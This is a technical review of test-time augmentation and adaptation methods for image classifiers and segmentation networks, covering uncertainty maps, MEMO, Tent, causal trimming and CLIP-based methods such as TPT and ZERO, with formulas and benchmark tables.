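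The results for spheres and street scenes clearly support the epistemic interpretation. Disagreement between views identified unfamiliar images about as well as disagreement between five separately trained networks, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, and it was a poor indicator of ambiguity. The lung results are less clear. Disagreement between views correlated with disagreement between radiologists at 0.35 to 0.38, and on malignant nodules the two measures detected the change equally well. Radiologists mostly disagree about a nodule's border, where networks also tend to be unstable, so the two maps can look alike without having the same cause.

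Kahl and colleagues conclude that their tests disprove the older claim. For vote entropy, the invariance argument is strong even without the experiments, but the researchers' measures only partly separated the two kinds of uncertainty on real medical scans. Stochastic segmentation networks, which learn to produce several plausible outlines, are a better option for users who want to know where doctors would disagree. On the two nodule datasets, they had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with the radiologists' disagreement.

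Deep ensembles were the most reliable method overall across five practical uses, including detecting failed segmentations and unfamiliar images. TTA was close behind on those two tasks. Test-time dropout was better at calibration but less consistent elsewhere. On the street scenes, its mutual information summed over the whole image scored 0.51 at detecting unfamiliar images, compared with 0.94 for TTA and 0.90 for the ensemble.

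The study calls TTA a lightweight alternative to an ensemble. This is true of training, since TTA requires one network instead of five. At test time, however, TTA took 16 passes per lung scan (eight mirrored versions, each with and without noise), while the ensemble took five. A hospital that processes many scans could therefore use more computation in total with TTA.

### Directing a doctor's attention

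A doctor needs the uncertainty to be high where the outline is wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested this for blood vessels in the retina, comparing TTA with six flipped and rotated views against 30 dropout passes and an ensemble of five networks on 20 test photographs. TTA did best. The table gives the AUC for ranking wrong pixels above correct ones by uncertainty.

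| Method | Passes | Dice | AUC for finding errors | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 30 | 0.763 | 0.722 | 2.65 |
| Five networks | 5 | 0.771 | 0.833 | 3.90 |
| TTA | 6 | 0.768 | 0.881 | 0.86 |

Maganti then simulated sending the most uncertain quarter of each image to a human. With TTA, the error rate on the remaining pixels was 1.3 percent, compared with 6.4 percent on the whole image. The quarter sent for review therefore contained about 85 percent of all errors. With dropout, it contained about 57 percent.

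A quarter of a 512-pixel square image is about 65,000 pixels, too many to check one by one, and vessels usually cover only 10 to 15 percent of a retinal photograph. The advantage over dropout may also depend on the set-up. Maganti applied dropout only once, just before the final layer, and measured uncertainty by variance for TTA but by mutual information for dropout. The single-pass network gets an AUC of 0.5 by default, although its own probabilities indicate uncertainty, since a pixel at 0.52 is more doubtful than one at 0.98. Without comparing TTA against those probabilities, the study can't show how much the extra views add.

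*Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) compares TTA with a single pass and finds less benefit. The researchers trained nnU-Net on CT scans from 45 patients to outline the lymph nodes and spleen, which are targets in a treatment that irradiates much of the body before a transplant. They tested on five patients in each of four splits. For TTA, they rotated the scans by up to 5 degrees, shifted them by up to five voxels and changed their intensity by up to 10 percent. They measured calibration only within 15 millimetres of the true or predicted border, because the large, easy background would otherwise dominate the result.

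| Method | Dice | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.838 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| One network, TTA | 0.837 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.838 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| One network, both | 0.837 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Five networks | 0.843 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| Five networks, TTA | 0.842 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Five networks, temperature scaling | 0.843 | 0.031 | 0.056 |

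TTA lowered the ECE of one network by about a third but did not improve its outlines. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE by half with a single pass, and adding TTA brought no further improvement. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' results, TTA did not raise Dice. These patients all lay on their backs in a fixed position, and the transformations were small, so the views probably gave the network little new information.

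Brioso and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty matched errors when a doctor reviews only the most uncertain voxels, up to 5 percent of the scan. Their average scan has 62 million voxels, so the doctor might still review about three million. The match improved most when the team combined temperature scaling with an average over several saved states of one network, rather than with TTA.

Temperature scaling can't improve such a ranking for a single network with two classes, because it moves all the probabilities towards or away from 0.5 without changing their order. Maganti likewise found that it left the AUC for finding errors unchanged. Rescaling several predictions before averaging them can change the ranking.

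Pixel entropy can also miss the most serious failure, in which the network misses an object entirely. If it finds no polyp in any view of a colonoscopy image, the predictions all agree on "background" and the map can show almost no uncertainty. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) tested several ways of summarizing the predictions from nine views, including the original. The best predictor of a Dice score below 0.50 was the number of views in which the network found no polyp, which worked better than mean entropy, maximum entropy, or the share of pixels on which the views disagreed. This count suits images known to contain a polyp, but in routine screening an empty prediction is often correct, so the count could raise many false alarms.

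## Averaging or adapting the model: corrupted images and MEMO

Disagreement between views can reveal that an image is unlike the training data, but it doesn't identify what the image shows. Researchers have tried two ways of using the views to improve predictions on corrupted images. TTA averages the predictions without changing the network, while some forms of test-time adaptation use the views to adjust the network before it predicts.

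### Plain averaging on ImageNet-C

The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It contains the ImageNet validation photographs with 15 types of simulated image corruption, each at five levels of severity. Three types are noise, four are blur, four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. The score is the mean corruption error (mCE). If $E_{c,s}$ is a network's error rate on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, then

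$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 1, or 100 in papers that multiply the result by 100. Because a model's error is divided by AlexNet's, a percentage point of error counts for more on types of damage that AlexNet handles fairly well.

Molchanov and colleagues tested the policies from their greedy search on ImageNet-C without repeating the search on corrupted images. Their ResNet-50 had an mCE of 0.687 with a centre crop. Random crops and flips made it worse, at 0.723 with five views and 0.701 with 20. The searched policies were also worse than the centre crop with five views, at 0.699, but better with ten (0.675) and 20 (0.673).

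The benchmark's format may explain part of the loss. ImageNet-C contains only the central 224-pixel square of each photograph, so a random crop cuts into a picture that has already lost its edges. Molchanov and colleagues kept the crop sizes they had set for full photographs, which they acknowledge may not be optimal, and would prefer a version of the benchmark with full-size corrupted images. However, ten fixed crops improved a standard ResNet-50's score in Kim and colleagues' 2020 experiments.

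Random crops helped every network on the corrupted CIFAR datasets, where the crops are much milder. The table gives the average error in percent, not divided by AlexNet's error.

| Dataset | Network | Single pass | 100 random crops | 100 searched views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-110 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG-16 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
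| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-110 | 35.3 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | VGG-16 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | WideResNet | 30.8 | 28.9 | 26.6 |

Distorting an already damaged image helps more than gentle crops and flips, which the researchers found somewhat counterintuitive. The networks were trained on strongly distorted images, which probably made them tolerant of such views.

### How MEMO adjusts the network

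Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, use the average prediction as a training signal instead of as the answer. For each test image, their method takes four steps:

1. Make $B$ random views of the image (64 for a ResNet-50).
2. Run the network on the views and compute the entropy of the average prediction.
3. Change all the network's parameters by one gradient step that lowers this entropy.
4. Classify the original image with the adjusted network, then restore the old parameters before the next image.

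MEMO creates views of the test image with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image and leaves out operations that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. It needs no label for the test image, but it assumes that every view shows the same class, so a good network should predict the same class for all of them with high confidence.

The choice of entropy matters. An alternative would be to compute the entropy of each view's prediction and lower the mean of those numbers. Two views and two classes are enough to show the difference:

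| Probability of A on the two views | Mean entropy of the views | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

In the first row, the network makes confident but conflicting predictions across the views. The mean entropy is as low as in the last row, so minimizing it would not resolve the conflict. The entropy of the average is at its two-class maximum and falls only if the predictions come to agree. In general, the entropy of the average equals the mean entropy of the views plus the mutual information that Kahl and colleagues used to measure disagreement in segmentation. Minimizing the entropy of the average therefore encourages both confidence and agreement.

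The gradient step tends to raise the probability of the class that already leads in the average prediction, so MEMO can reinforce the same errors as TTA. On Image 2 from the first section, B wrongly leads in the average, so TTA predicts B. MEMO still predicts A unless the step is large enough to overcome A's lead of 0.15 on the original image. On Image 1, where the average is right, a small step can leave an error uncorrected.

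### One test image or a whole batch

Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with TTA over the same kind of AugMix views and with two forms of test-time adaptation that don't need views. The first recomputes batch normalization statistics. Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can work with a single image if the stored statistics keep most of the weight:

$$\nu = \frac{16}{17}\,\nu_{\text{train}} + \frac{1}{17}\,\nu_{\text{test}},$$

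where $\nu$ is the mean or the variance of a signal. If a signal had a mean of 10 in training and has a mean of 7 on a foggy photograph, the layer uses 9.82. With a batch of 256 test images, Zhang and colleagues gave the new statistics half of the weight, which would make the mean 8.5.

The second method, Tent, also takes gradient steps to lower entropy. It uses the mean entropy over a batch of different test images, here 64, and changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers. The researchers ran one version that was reset after each batch and another that was never reset, so it kept learning throughout the test.

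Besides ImageNet-C, they tested on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 artistic and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard to classify. RVT is a vision transformer designed for robustness. The table gives mCE times 100 for ImageNet-C and error in percent for the other two test sets.

| Method | Test images per update | ResNet-50, C | ResNet-50, R | ResNet-50, A | RVT, C | RVT, R | RVT, A |
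|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | None | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| TTA | None | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Single-image normalization | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Batch normalization | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
| Tent, with resets | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | – | – | – |
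| Tent, no resets | 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

Among the methods that use one image at a time, MEMO did best on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. But MEMO includes single-image normalization by default. Normalization alone accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points gained by the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but only 1.4 of the 8.8 points gained by RVT.

Methods that use batches have a large advantage on ImageNet-C because each of its test sets has one type of damage at one severity. A batch of 64 foggy photographs shows how fog changes the network's signals, which is hard to tell from one photograph. The images in ImageNet-A don't share a type of damage, and the batch methods barely helped the ResNet-50 on them and made RVT worse. A camera would also produce mixed batches if its images were affected by fog, blur and darkness in quick succession.

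Better training helped as much as any of these methods. A ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 53.6 on ImageNet-C in a single pass, slightly better than the standard network with Tent. Adding MEMO to this ResNet-50 improved its score to 49.8, and adding Tent without resets instead improved it to 43.5.

On ImageNet-A, plain averaging with TTA had a lower error than MEMO for four of the six networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. The standard ResNet-50 gets all of these images wrong, so changing its predictions cannot increase its error, and its small gains mean little. The results for stronger networks are more informative. For a ResNeXt-101 trained on billions of Instagram images, TTA lowered the error from 54.9 to 49.1 percent, and MEMO lowered it to 43.2 percent.

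### Where averaging fails

TTA lowered the error of all four main networks on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but raised their mCE on ImageNet-C. The results for a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C, which are broken down by type of corruption, help explain this. The table gives the error in percent at the mildest and most severe levels.

| Damage | Mild, single pass | Mild, TTA | Mild, MEMO | Severe, single pass | Severe, TTA | Severe, MEMO |
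|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| JPEG compression | 16.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Defocus blur | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 26.4 |
| Low contrast | 9.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 28.3 |

Averaging helped with noise and compression at every severity level. With blur and low contrast, it helped when the damage was mild and hurt when it was severe. A likely reason is that AugMix blends shifted and rotated copies of the image, which smooths out noise but adds blur and flattens contrast. If so, the losses come from the choice of views rather than from averaging itself.

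Across CIFAR-10-C, the error was 22.5 percent with a single pass, 19.9 with TTA and 19.6 with MEMO. At the most severe level, low contrast and three kinds of blur (defocus, motion and zoom) account for about four fifths of MEMO's lead over TTA. MEMO makes its final prediction on the original image, so it avoids classifying the blurrier copies. On undamaged CIFAR-10 images, both methods reduced the error from 9.2 percent to 7.3.

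These studies therefore offer only a limited comparison of averaging and adapting. Averaging over AugMix views made all four of Zhang and colleagues' networks worse, but averaging over Molchanov and colleagues' searched views improved a different ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. None of the studies compared MEMO with a searched policy on the same network, or averaged the adapted network's predictions over several views.

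### What the views and the agreement contribute

Ablations measured how much each part of MEMO contributes. For RVT on ImageNet-C, lowering the entropy of the prediction on the original image alone gave an mCE of 47.9, hardly better than the 48.0 from single-image normalization. Lowering the mean entropy of the predictions on altered copies gave 41.2, and lowering the entropy of the averaged prediction gave 40.6. Most of the gain therefore comes from making the network more confident on altered copies, and encouraging its predictions to agree adds only 0.6 points. On ImageNet-A, lowering the mean entropy did slightly better, with 69.7 percent error against 69.8.

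The views mattered much less for the standard ResNet-50. It scored 70.4 on ImageNet-C without them and 69.9 with them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to isolate agreement by minimizing the cross-entropy between the predictions for each pair of views. This did slightly worse than MEMO on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 20.0 percent. The objective rewards confidence as well as agreement, although they describe it as rewarding only agreement. When two views give the same prediction, their cross-entropy is the entropy of that prediction, so it is 0.673 if both give A a probability of 0.60 and 0.056 if both give it 0.99. Minimizing only the mutual information would have been a cleaner test.

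Replacing AugMix with ordinary crops and flips raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.6 to 20.2 percent and made almost no difference on uncorrupted images.

### Computing cost

The researchers timed a ResNet-50 on one graphics card:

| Method | Views | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image normalization | None | 0.025 |
| TTA | 4 | 0.063 |
| MEMO | 4 | 0.104 |
| TTA | 64 | 0.774 |
| MEMO | 64 | 0.975 |

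With 64 views, MEMO took 26 percent longer than TTA and 39 times as long as single-image normalization. Most of the time went into making the views one after another on the processor, which better software could do in parallel. With four views, where making the views matters less, MEMO took 64 percent longer than TTA. On ImageNet-R, four or eight views gave a substantial part of the gain.

MEMO has two drawbacks that these times don't reflect. A gradient step needs more memory than a forward pass, and the researchers had to halve the number of views for the ResNeXt-101 to fit it on their GPU. Each image also needs its own adjusted network, so a server can't simply classify many images together as it can with TTA. Tent runs each image through the network only once, plus the backward pass for the gradient, but it has to wait for a full batch, so it is unsuitable when a user needs an answer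 for one photograph.

### Objections to minimizing entropy

A network can be confidently wrong. If it has learned to associate open water with sharks, it may label a scuba diver a shark with very low entropy on every view, and an entropy-based update won't correct the mistake. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* that many methods try to avoid learning from errors by updating only on confident predictions, which doesn't help when the errors are confident. DeYO, a 2024 method, tries to address this by destroying the object's shape in a copy of the image and checking whether the prediction depended on that shape. It then updates mainly on the images whose predictions did. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a vision transformer on ImageNet-R, DeYO raised accuracy from 41.8 to 46.9 percent, while Tent reached 42.1.

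Another objection is that repeated updates can ruin the network. A network that gives the same class a probability of 1 on every image has predictions with zero entropy, the lowest possible. When Zhang and colleagues stopped restoring the parameters in preliminary experiments, MEMO drifted towards this state. Restoring them after every image prevents the drift, but the network then learns nothing from earlier images.

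Tent instead limits the damage by changing few parameters. The usual version lowered RVT's error on ImageNet-R from 52.3 to 50.7 percent, while a version that changed all of RVT's parameters raised it to 74.1 percent. Even the usual version raised RVT's error on ImageNet-A by 8.2 points.

Lower entropy also means higher confidence, whether or not the network has become more accurate. Suppose a network labels 60 percent of foggy photographs correctly with a mean confidence of 0.60. If adaptation raises its accuracy to 62 percent and its confidence to 0.80, the ECE is at least 0.18. Averaging probabilities has the opposite tendency, since it never raises confidence above the mean confidence of the views. The *MEMO* paper reports only error rates, so the size of adaptation's effect on its networks' calibration is unknown.

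Temperature scaling could correct the overconfidence, but it needs labelled images with similar damage. The 2026 prompt-tuning method mentioned earlier changes the objective instead by setting a target confidence.

### Removing what changes between views

Liu and colleagues' own method, causal trimming, uses the views to identify features to ignore. A classifier's last layer typically takes the dot product of an image's features, a list of numbers, with a stored template for each class, and the class with the largest result is the prediction. Causal trimming computes the features of the original image and many altered copies, finds the direction in which they vary most (the first principal component), and removes that direction from both the features and the templates. It also keeps a running average of the trimmed templates across test batches.

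Suppose an image has two features, shape and background. The original image has features (1, 3), and two altered copies have (1, 2) and (1, 1). The template for the correct class, A, is (2, −1), and the template for B is (0, 1). On the original image, A scores 2 − 3 = −1 and B scores 3, so the prediction is B. Averaging the features gives (1, 2), for which A scores 0 and B scores 2, so the error remains. Only the background feature varies, so trimming sets it to zero in all three images. A then scores 2 and B scores 0, so the prediction becomes A.

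In this example, averaging keeps the part of the background feature that all the views share, while trimming removes it. Trimming can therefore correct some errors that averaging would not, however many views were used. But it can also remove useful information. Colour helps to identify a strawberry, for example, but the method would discard it if the transformations changed colours.

Liu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 (10,000 newer photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet) and Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals). SHOT is an earlier method that trains the network on its own confident labels. All figures are accuracy in percent.

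| Method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 41.83 | 62.97 | 62.31 |
| Tent | 42.08 | 63.09 | 62.29 |
| SHOT | 48.79 | 63.32 | 80.28 |
| Causal trimming | 43.59 | 63.33 | 70.17 |
| Causal trimming with gradient updates | 48.81 | 63.44 | 83.70 |

Trimming helped on all three datasets without any gradient steps. The version with gradient updates uses part of SHOT's objective, and on ImageNet-R it classified about six more of the 30,000 images correctly than SHOT did. But on a toxic-comment detection test, SHOT lowered accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 55.4 to 13.9 percent, while trimming raised it to 71.8 percent.

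These gains are probably larger than a user would get. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test labels, and for trimming they searched up to 128 combinations of the number of copies and the number of directions to remove. The 0.36-point gain on ImageNet-V2 amounts to 36 more images classified correctly, a difference that such a search could produce by chance.

The transformation is also hard to choose in advance. On Camelyon17, changes in stain colour, chosen because hospitals stain tissue differently, gave 70.2 percent, while a general-purpose set of random transformations gave 79.7 percent. Estimating the direction well took 128 or more copies per image, at least twice as many as MEMO used. The study doesn't include ImageNet-C, MEMO or plain averaging of predictions, so it doesn't show whether trimming is a better use of the same copies.

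### Plankton in a Swiss lake

Simulated fog and noise only roughly approximate the changes a classifier encounters in use. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, used images from an underwater camera that photographs plankton in Lake Greifensee all year. They trained networks on about 29,500 labelled images from 35 classes, then labelled up to 1,000 images from each of ten other days. The camera and its position stayed the same. A MobileNet classified 92 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 77 percent of images from the new days.

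Day-to-day changes in the mix of species explained little of the drop in accuracy. Measured accuracy was consistently lower than the accuracy expected from each day's mix of classes. The organisms must therefore have looked different, although no single property, such as blur or colour, stood out as the cause.

For TTA, they averaged predictions over four equally spaced rotations. A drifting organism can face any way, so rotation should preserve the label, and training had already included rotated images. The table gives accuracy on the ten days for BEiT, a vision transformer. "Targeted" training adds transformations that imitate the properties the network had proved most sensitive to.

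| Networks | Training | Single view | Four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Basic | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| One | Targeted | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Three | Basic | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| Three | Targeted | 81.8% | 82.9% |

Rotations helped in all four cases, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Three networks with one view each did better than one network with four rotations, and needed three passes instead of four. Chen and colleagues chose their final combination (last row) using the same ten days, and warn that its accuracy on new days may be lower.

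They did not test any method that adjusts the network. The camera produces many unlabelled images each day, so Tent or batch normalization would be easy to apply. But one class dominated one of the ten days, and statistics from such a day would reflect the mix of species as well as any change in their appearance.

Entropy minimization could also interfere with a safeguard that worked well on the lake, which was to accept only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90. The final combination was less confident on the new days, and its low-confidence predictions were wrong more often. The threshold kept 63 percent of the images and raised precision averaged over classes from 0.78 to 0.92, while recall fell from 0.82 to 0.64. A method that raises confidence on unfamiliar images would let more errors past the threshold.

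## Voting over crops with CLIP

Researchers have also applied entropy minimization to CLIP, an image classifier that needs no training on the classes it recognizes. A simple vote over the crops that CLIP classifies with high confidence has often worked as well as adapting the model, or better, although on some kinds of image the vote does worse than a single pass.

### Classifying with text descriptions

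*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features) and another that does the same for a text. Training made the features of matching images and texts similar.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose description best matches the image. Let $v$ be the image's feature vector and $w_c$ the vector for the description of class $c$, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is $v \cdot w_c$, and the logit for class $c$ is $s\, v \cdot w_c$, where $s$ is a fixed multiplier. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities, which can change considerably when the features change slightly. Suppose $s$ is 100, the only classes are dog and cat,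 and a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to the dog description and 0.25 to the cat description. The logits are 27 and 25, so CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. If a crop moves both similarities to 0.26, the probability drops to 0.50.

### Tuning the prompt on one image

The wording around the class name, called the prompt, affects accuracy. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, adjust it separately for every test image. Their method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), usually works as follows:

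1. Make 63 random crops and flips of the photograph and add the original.
2. Keep the tenth of the views with the lowest prediction entropy, which is six views.
3. Average their probabilities and take one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average. The step changes only the numbers that represent the words "a photo of a".
4. Classify the original image with the adjusted prompt, then restore the old prompt.

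TPT uses the same objective as MEMO but leaves both of CLIP's networks unchanged and discards views for which CLIP's predictions are uncertain. Shu and colleagues added this filter because a random crop may leave out the object. They reported that TPT raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points on four variants of ImageNet.

### Why tuning rarely changes the winner

Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that the gradient step is mostly unnecessary. As with MEMO, the step favours the class that already has the highest average probability, so tuning seldom changes which class ranks first.

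A formula from Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, shows why. Let $L$ be the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ over N views, and let $z_{jc}$ and $p_{jc}$ be the logit and probability of class $c$ on view $j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{jc}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c'} p_{jc}\,p_{jc'} \ln\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_{c'}}.$$

With two classes, the derivative of the entropy with respect to A's logit is negative whenever A has the higher average probability, so lowering the entropy pushes A's logit up on every view. The derivative's size depends on $p_{jA}\,p_{jB}$, which is 0.25 for a view that gives each class 0.5 and 0.0099 for a view that gives one class 0.99. The confident views that TPT keeps therefore contribute the least to the update.

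This describes the push on each logit separately, but all the logits depend on one shared prompt. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that only 61.5 percent of the actual changes went in the direction of the push. Farina and colleagues provide better evidence by directly counting how often tuning left the top class of the average unchanged. It did so for 95.7 percent of ImageNet images and between 91.2 and 96.8 percent of images in the four variants. Among the tenth of ImageNet images with the most uncertain averages, the figure was still above 82 percent.

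The formal proof adds little to these counts. It assumes that tuning reduces the entropy to zero, which leaves only one class with any probability, and that the original winner keeps some probability. These assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion, and a single gradient step doesn't reduce the entropy to zero.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also measured how much each stage of the procedure contributes to accuracy on ImageNet-A. Selecting views by entropy added 18.9 percentage points, combining them added 2.1, and the gradient step lowered accuracy by 0.03. They cite *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) as reaching a similar conclusion by other means.

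### Overconfident crops and the vote

If tuning doesn't change the top class, a user can skip it and take the class with the highest average probability. Farina and colleagues warn that the averaged probabilities are unreliable, because CLIP is overconfident on the crops that pass the filter. Its ECE was 1.9 percent on the original ImageNet photographs and 13.2 percent on the kept crops. On ImageNet-A, it rose from 8.3 to 22.2 percent.

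They attribute the overconfidence to the transformations, but the filter probably contributes. Keeping the six most confident predictions out of 64 would raise the mean confidence even if CLIP were well calibrated on the full set. Measuring ECE on all 64 views would separate the two effects.

ZERO keeps the most confident 30 percent of the 64 views, about 19, and sets the softmax temperature to zero. Each remaining view then gives its top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so averaging the views is the same as counting votes. ZERO leaves the model unchanged, so it is test-time augmentation rather than test-time adaptation, despite the paper's title.

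Voting and averaging can disagree when one view is much more confident than the others:

| View | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | A |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | B |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | B |
| **Average** | **0.567** | **0.393** | **0.04** | **B, by 2 to 1** |

The average favours A because of view 1, while the vote favours B. Lowering the temperature gradually moves the result from the average to the vote. At a temperature of 0.5, A still leads by 0.53 to 0.46, but at 0.25 B leads by 0.56 to 0.44. Voting corrects an error if view 1 is a crop of background that CLIP confidently misreads, but introduces one if view 1 is the only crop that shows the object clearly.

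If the votes tie, ZERO goes through the discarded views, starting with the most confident, until one breaks the tie. Farina and colleagues tried six other tie-breaking rules and found no consistent difference.

They cite Condorcet's jury theorem to support voting. The theorem assumes that votes are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that votes from crops of one photograph are not. They tested the argument by pooling CLIP's predictions for different photographs of the same class. Errors should vary much more across different photographs than across crops of one photograph, so the test provides little evidence about how much voting over crops helps.

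### Weighting views by mean shift

In *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) combine the views' features instead of their predictions. They assume that useful crops have similar features, while a crop that misses the object is likely to be an outlier. Their method, MTA, looks for the point where the features are densest and compares that point with the class descriptions.

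MTA is based on mean shift, an algorithm that repeatedly moves a point to the weighted mean of its neighbours. Suppose four views each had only one feature, with values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0. The ordinary mean is 2.0, which is not close to any view. If mean shift starts at 1.0 and the weights fall off quickly with distance, the outlier has almost no effect and the point stays at 1.0.

MTA also learns a weight $y_i$ for each view. It alternates between two updates until they settle:

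$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i y_i K(f_i - m)\, f_i}{\sum_i y_i K(f_i - m)}, \qquad y_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{K(f_i - m) + \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j}{\lambda_y}\right).$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector of view $i$, $m$ is the current point, and $K$ is largest when the two are close. The weights sum to 1, and $\lambda$ and $\lambda_y$ are constants. Each $w_{ij}$ is the dot product of the class probabilities of views $i$ and $j$. It is 0.82 if both views predict (0.9, 0.1), and 0.18 if one predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). A view therefore gains weight if it is near $m$ or if it agrees with other highly weighted views.

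The method needs no gradients through CLIP, so it works with a commercial service that returns only features. But if most crops miss the object and show similar background, the densest point will represent the background.

### Accuracy, time and memory

The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image network. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. The MTA figures come from Zanella and Ben Ayed, and the others from Farina and colleagues. The two papers' single-pass and TPT scores are almost identical.

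| Method | ImageNet | A | V2 | R | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 66.7 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 | 59.1 |
| Single pass, seven prompts | 68.3 | 49.9 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 | 61.2 |
| TPT | 69.0 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| MTA | 69.3 | 57.4 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 48.6 | 63.2 |
| ZERO | 69.3 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| ZERO, seven prompts | 71.2 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 80.8 | 50.6 | 66.1 |

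ZERO beat TPT on all five datasets, most clearly on ImageNet-A. Farina and colleagues chose the 30 percent cutoff using ImageNet's validation images, but this hardly matters, because TPT's 10 percent cutoff gave a slightly higher mean of 64.0.

Much of the improvement on the other datasets is available without crops. Combining seven generic prompts, such as different phrasings of "a photo of a", takes only one pass through the image network, because the text features can be computed once and stored. On ImageNet-R, this was more accurate than ZERO with one prompt. A bigger network helps even more. A single pass through CLIP with ViT-L/14 had a mean accuracy of 70.7 percent, 4.6 points above ZERO with seven prompts on the smaller network, and needs far less computation than 64 passes.

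These results also don't show that voting is better than averaging. TPT classifies the original image, so it differs from ZERO in both its tuning and the input to its final prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam report that other ways of combining the selected views gained at most 0.20 points, which suggests that choosing between voting and averaging matters much less than choosing the views.

ZERO's advantage over TPT is clearer in speed and memory use. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, TPT took 0.57 seconds and used 17.7 gigabytes of memory per image, while ZERO took 0.06 seconds and used 1.4 gigabytes. TPT changes the prompt, so it must run and backpropagate through the text network for all 1,000 class descriptions, whereas ZERO reuses stored text features. The gap would be smaller with fewer classes.

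### Whether low entropy picks out good crops

TPT and ZERO both rely on the confidence filter. On ImageNet-A, the filter raised accuracy by 18.9 points, from about 40 to 59 percent. A single pass scores about 48 percent, so using the crops without filtering them appears to be worse than not using them.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested the filter in more detail with an AUC, here the probability that a random correct view of an image has lower entropy than a random incorrect one. The AUC was 0.788 across all images. It fell to 0.503, no better than chance, on fixable errors, where the average over the selected views was wrong but at least one of the 64 views was right. A second image network, a ResNet-50, gave 0.501.

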